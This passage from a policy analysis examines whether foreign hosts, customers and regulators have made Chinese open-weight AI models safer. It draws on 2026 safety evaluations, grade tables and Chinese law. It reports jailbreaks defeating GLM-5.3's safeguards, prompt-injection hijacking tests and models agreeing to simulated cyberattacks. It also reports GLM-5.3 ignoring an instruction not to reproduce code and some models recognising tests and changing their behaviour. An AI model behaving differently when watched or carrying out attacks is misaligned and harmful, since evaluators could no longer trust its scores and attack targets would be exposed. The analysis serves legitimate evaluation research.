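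The evidence better supports the view that hosts and buyers add the safeguards they want themselves. Microsoft filters the models' answers and has retrained one model, Amazon and Google sell filters, and Airbnb controls where its data goes. DeepSeek has little reason to repeat this work. It earns nothing when Microsoft sells access to a DeepSeek model released under the MIT licence, and Microsoft's filter makes the model acceptable to customers who might otherwise have complained.

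Buyers seem to have some effect on disclosure. MiniMax says it published its EU training-data summary to support customers who want to use its model in Europe, and DeepSeek wrote its V4 documentation partly for companies that build products on the model. Both documents help customers' lawyers and engineers, but neither required the developer to make its model safer.

A weakness of leaving safety to hosts is that Microsoft's filter, like a device ban, doesn't stop someone who downloads the weights from using them to attack a bank. Microsoft's customers don't suffer directly from that use, so they have little reason to demand that DeepSeek test for dangerous abilities before release.

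Hosts could change this by setting a minimum standard. They can turn a model away because they have many others; Microsoft already had more than 1,800 in its catalogue in early 2025. But a host that acts alone may lose customers to a rival that lists the model, which a shared standard would prevent. *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US Commerce Department set best practices for how cloud companies test models from developers it regards as untrusted. Hosts could, however, follow such practices by testing the models and adding more filters themselves, so the practices would affect Chinese developers only if hosts could not sell a model that failed.

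### What the new licences could change

Large companies that resell K3 need an agreement with Moonshot, which gives them some leverage. In an invented example, a host expects to sell $50 million of access to K3 a year and would pay Moonshot $10 million of that. If the host insists on an independent safety evaluation that costs Moonshot $2 million, Moonshot is still $8 million better off agreeing than losing the deal. DeepSeek would lose no fee by refusing the same request for V4, because the host doesn't have to pay DeepSeek to offer the model.

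This works only if Moonshot believes that the host would turn down the deal. Moonshot may doubt that if other hosts are ready to sell K3 without conditions. The host may also prefer to use its bargaining power to get a lower price. And it can keep selling older Kimi models, whose licences impose much lighter requirements on it.

In August 2026, Amazon offered neither K3 nor DeepSeek-V4 on Bedrock. DeepSeek-V4 needs no agreement, so Amazon's slowness to offer K3 is not evidence that it is holding out for better terms.

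The House committees worry that the new licences give Chinese developers more power over their customers. They expect that models that are cheap to adopt will become expensive to rely on and hard to replace. DoorDash's experience suggests that a developer's power depends on how the customer uses the model. DoorDash could stop using most of its Chinese models immediately, so it could credibly threaten to do so if a developer refused a reasonable request. The threat is much weaker for the one model that would take six months to replace. A company is therefore in the best position to ask for safety tests before it builds a model into its systems.

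## Safety tests of Chinese models, and other explanations for the results

If foreign customers and regulators had made Chinese models safer, tests of successive models should show it. The tests published in 2026 mostly show Chinese models becoming much better at cyberattacks while still agreeing to carry them out, although Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted some kinds of misuse better than its Chinese competitors. No tester investigated why developers trained their models the way they did. Chinese law, industry commitments and scientific publishing explain some of the results at least as well as foreign pressure does.

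### GLM-5.3 and its delayed release

Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen safety and security controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai credits every improvement to post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks, and says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Developers usually also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, so Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 to refuse more while making it more capable.

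After GLM-5.3's weights were released, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked the model to carry out 13 simulated attacks, each requiring it to plan several dependent steps and recover from failures. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so.

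Anthropic researchers also tested the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's results also suggest that the safeguards are weak. Nobody outside Z.ai is known to have tested the model as it was before the two-week delay, so the extra work may have improved its safeguards without making them strong.

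Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3's ability to attack, but not its safeguards. It used ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards taking control using each of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level on eight flaws and GLM-5.2 on none. Each task cost an estimated $17 or so in usage fees. The institute cautioned that a real browser has further protections, and that the model's training data may have included discussions of these flaws.

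### Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek

The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They asked K3 to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

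UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. The testers switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, so their scores do not show how often the public versions would have refused.

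CAISI tested safety more broadly in July in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares GLM-5.2 with versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6:

- Hijacking: CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model handled for a user. GLM-5.2 never followed publicly known attacks of this kind. It also withstood more attempts with tailored attacks than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the American ones.
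- Openly malicious questions: CAISI asked for help with 30 plainly malicious hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- Writing exploits: GLM-5.2 refused none of 10 tasks in which it worked step by step towards an exploit.
- Biology: GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

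GLM-5.2 therefore recognised a malicious request when the user stated the purpose, but would do similar work when the user presented it as a technical task. Refusing all such tasks would hinder defenders, who also write exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Baptista and Chen explain that Anthropic handles this by giving only vetted organisations access to Mythos, a version of its model without the cybersecurity safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot restrict access in this way.

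CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only ability and cost. CAISI judged the model to be about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

The main earlier evidence on DeepSeek's safety is an evaluation that CAISI published in September 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested the original R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and it blocked none.

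### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on 37 indicators, including safety test results, published risk evaluations and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the companies against fixed standards, using evidence the institute gathered until 3 June 2026. The winter column gives the previous overall grade, from December 2025.

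| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F |
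| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba got their best scores on current harms, which includes how their models behave in standard safety tests. In that category they scored close to OpenAI and Google and above Meta. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, so an F for risk assessment does not prove that a company did no testing. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

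### No clear improvement as foreign use grew

Between June and August 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models improved quickly at writing exploits, but testers found no sign that the models had become more likely to refuse such work.

| Model | Released | ExploitBench score | Behaviour in attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 21% (CAISI) | Refused none of 10 exploit-writing tasks |
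| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% (UK AISI / CAISI) | Safeguards stopped neither exploit writing nor the network attack |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 52% (Japan's AI Safety Institute) | Refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios |

The three ExploitBench tests differed somewhat in set-up, but GLM-5.2 scored between 21% and 24% in all of them, so the ranking is probably right. The refusal results come from different tasks and are harder to compare. Three months is also too short for a new foreign demand to change how a company trains its models.

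Evidence on whether DeepSeek's models have become safer over a longer period is mixed. Microsoft found no improvement in safety between R1 and its May 2025 update. CAISI included DeepSeek V4 in its 2026 safety tests, but it had changed some of the tests since 2025, so comparing the two years' scores directly would be misleading.

Overall grades fell for Z.ai and DeepSeek and stayed the same for Alibaba between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the later edition. Alibaba rose from D+ to C- on current harms and from F to D- on safety frameworks, but fell from D+ to D- on governance. The institute had added two indicators on current harms and a new expert to the panel, so small changes in grade may not reflect changes at the company.

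Companies that earn more abroad do not clearly perform better either. MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, would be the most informative case, but neither the index nor CAISI's published evaluations cover it. Z.ai and Alibaba have almost identical scores, 0.88 and 0.87 out of a possible 4.3, although Alibaba's much larger business depends less on selling AI models abroad.

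Mistral came last, even though it is based in the EU and has signed the whole General-purpose AI Code of Practice. This counts against the idea that exposure to EU rules makes a developer safer. But the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so the next edition will be a fairer test.

American companies seem to have responded to legal deadlines. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated safety frameworks as compliance dates in the EU and American states approached. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published frameworks, but they may not have been legally required to write them.

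### The comparison that is missing

None of these evaluations compares developers by how much they earn abroad. A researcher could do so by running the same tests, without any filters, on successive models from each of the seven main developers and comparing the results with each company's foreign revenue. The researcher would also need to control for the models' general ability, since a more capable model may follow its safety training better.

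In an invented example, developer A earns 60% of its revenue abroad and developer B 5%. Over two years, A's model goes from refusing 40% of dangerous biology requests to refusing 70%, and B's goes from 40% to 60%. The part of the improvement that might come from foreign markets is the difference between the two gains:

*(70 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 10 percentage points*

The researcher should then check a behaviour that Chinese law requires of both companies. If A's gain was also 10 points larger on that behaviour, A probably spent more on safety training of every kind. If the two companies' gains were equal, foreign markets would be a better explanation for the extra biology refusals. With only seven developers, one unusual company could still change the result, so the researcher should also find out when each foreign demand arrived and what the company's engineers did next.

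### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Several of the testers have an interest in the result. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and presented its 2025 findings on DeepSeek partly as a matter of American national security. Anthropic loses customers if businesses choose GLM-5.3. Z.ai and DeepSeek have the opposite interest when they report their own scores.

The testers got similar results where they measured the same thing. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, and the Japanese institute measured 52.1%. CAISI's figure was about 61%, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task. CAISI also published results that favour Z.ai, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which makes it less likely that CAISI chose its tests to embarrass Chinese companies.

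The larger problem with CAISI's safeguard comparisons is that CAISI tested different kinds of product. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, but used the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on. The results fairly represent what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can do with it, but they understate the protection a customer gets from a host that adds filters, and perhaps from Z.ai's own service. CAISI warns that tests through the developers' own services could give different results.

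In the safety report it added to its R1 paper, DeepSeek tested the model with and without the filter that runs on its service. It rated the model alone as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the model with the filter as clearly safer.

Small changes to a test can also reverse its result. In the Japanese institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 and seemed far weaker than GLM-5.2. The institute found that the model had not submitted its work for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings that governed how the model received its own earlier reasoning, the score rose to 8.34. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than GLM-5.2.

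A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Neo Research, an AI safety lab in Singapore, put several Chinese models in fictional situations that seemed to threaten their goals or continued operation. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026) reports that several recognised the test and changed their behaviour, and that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for test awareness. A good score from such a model may therefore overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use.

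For open-weight models, even a reliable score describes only the version that the developer released, not the copies that users have modified.

Even a perfect test would not reveal a developer's motive. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to resist hijacking because foreign businesses asked for it, but Chinese businesses also want an assistant that won't obey instructions in a stranger's email. The model may also have learned some of its refusals by accident. If a developer trains a model on answers from an American model, as the House select committee says DeepSeek did, the new model can learn the American model's refusals too.

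### Chinese law

China has regulated chatbots for longer than the EU has regulated general-purpose models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

A 2024 technical standard, which later became a national standard, sets out how companies should do the assessment. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as discrimination, inciting separatism and violating someone's privacy, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It must also write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. To discourage companies from making a model refuse everything, the standard limits refusals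 to 5% of a third set of questions, which are harmless.

These rules explain Chinese models' political refusals much better than foreign demand does, since foreign governments and customers complain about the censorship. The censorship remains when outsiders run DeepSeek's weights themselves, which shows that regulation can change a model's weights and affect users in other countries.

Chinese law may also help explain why Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms than on risk assessment. Safety tests on discrimination, violence or privacy resemble the questions that Chinese companies already have to prepare for. The Future of Life Institute's experts similarly wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". They based this judgement on public documents and a survey, and did not observe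 how the companies made their decisions.

The standard is a weaker explanation for GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious hacking requests, because the questions it requires models to refuse are mainly about political content, extremism and discrimination. Zhipu might have gone further because of Chinese criminal law, foreign customers or its own engineers' concerns, and the test results are consistent with all three.

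Labelling is a clearer case. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's data. Similar EU duties took effect almost a year later. If a Chinese image generator was already labelling its pictures in early 2026, Chinese law is a more likely cause than EU law.

The Interim Measures do not apply to services offered only outside mainland China, so they cannot directly explain safeguards that exist only in overseas products. Italian warnings about false answers are one such safeguard. Researchers could look for others by comparing the Chinese and overseas versions of the same assistant.

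### Standards, industry commitments and scientific journals

Official Chinese guidance also covers the severe risks that concern the EU's AI Office. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI safety governance framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revised version discusses loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is voluntary, but companies may follow it because they expect binding rules later.

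In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up risk management teams and test their models for safety. These commitments plausibly explain safety work that no foreign regulator had yet demanded. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful procedures for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with separate safety work by its Qwen and security teams.

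But companies do not always keep such promises. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed an international pledge to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the institute found that the company still had none. Zhipu risked little by breaking the pledge, since no government had made market access conditional on it.

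Publication in *Nature* best explains DeepSeek's 12-page safety report on R1. The journal published the R1 paper in September 2025, and DeepSeek added details about training data and safety after the reviewers asked for them. The reviewers' comments and DeepSeek's responses are public, so the evidence of a cause is stronger here than for most safety measures at Chinese companies. The review affected only what DeepSeek disclosed, because the company had released R1 eight months earlier and millions of people already had the model.

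Journal reviewers can ask for safety tests only when a company wants to publish in their journal. Moonshot included safety evaluations in its own technical report on Kimi K2, although no journal reviewers required them. It may have wanted the respect of other researchers, who increasingly expect such a section, or the trust of business customers who read the report.

### Where Chinese and EU demands overlap

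The cause is easiest to identify where only one government demands a measure.

| Measure | Chinese demand | EU demand | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing politically sensitive questions | Required for public services | None | Chinese law |
| Training-data summary on the EU template | None | Required | EU law or European customers |
| Labels on generated content | Required since September 2025 | Required since August 2026 | Chinese law for early labels; unclear for later ones |
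| Records of where training data came from | Part of the security assessment | Part of the technical documentation | Unclear |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required for major cyber incidents | Required for systemic-risk models | Unclear |
| Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Voluntary guidance and commitments | Required for systemic-risk models | Unclear |

The timing of tests for biological weapons risk may eventually help show whether EU law or Chinese guidance led developers to run them. If a developer first tested whether its models could help with biological weapons just after one of them passed the EU threshold, and sent the results to the AI Office, EU law would be the likely cause. If developers with no European business began the same tests at the same time, Chinese guidance would be the better explanation.

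It is unclear why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. The company announced the delay 12 days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and dated its EU training-data summary a week after the announcement, before it released the weights. This timing is consistent with Z.ai wanting to satisfy the EU. But Anthropic had already limited access to a model with similar abilities, and Beijing was considering its own limits on the release of advanced models. The only reason Z.ai gave publicly was the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, which could have worried officials in both Beijing and Brussels.
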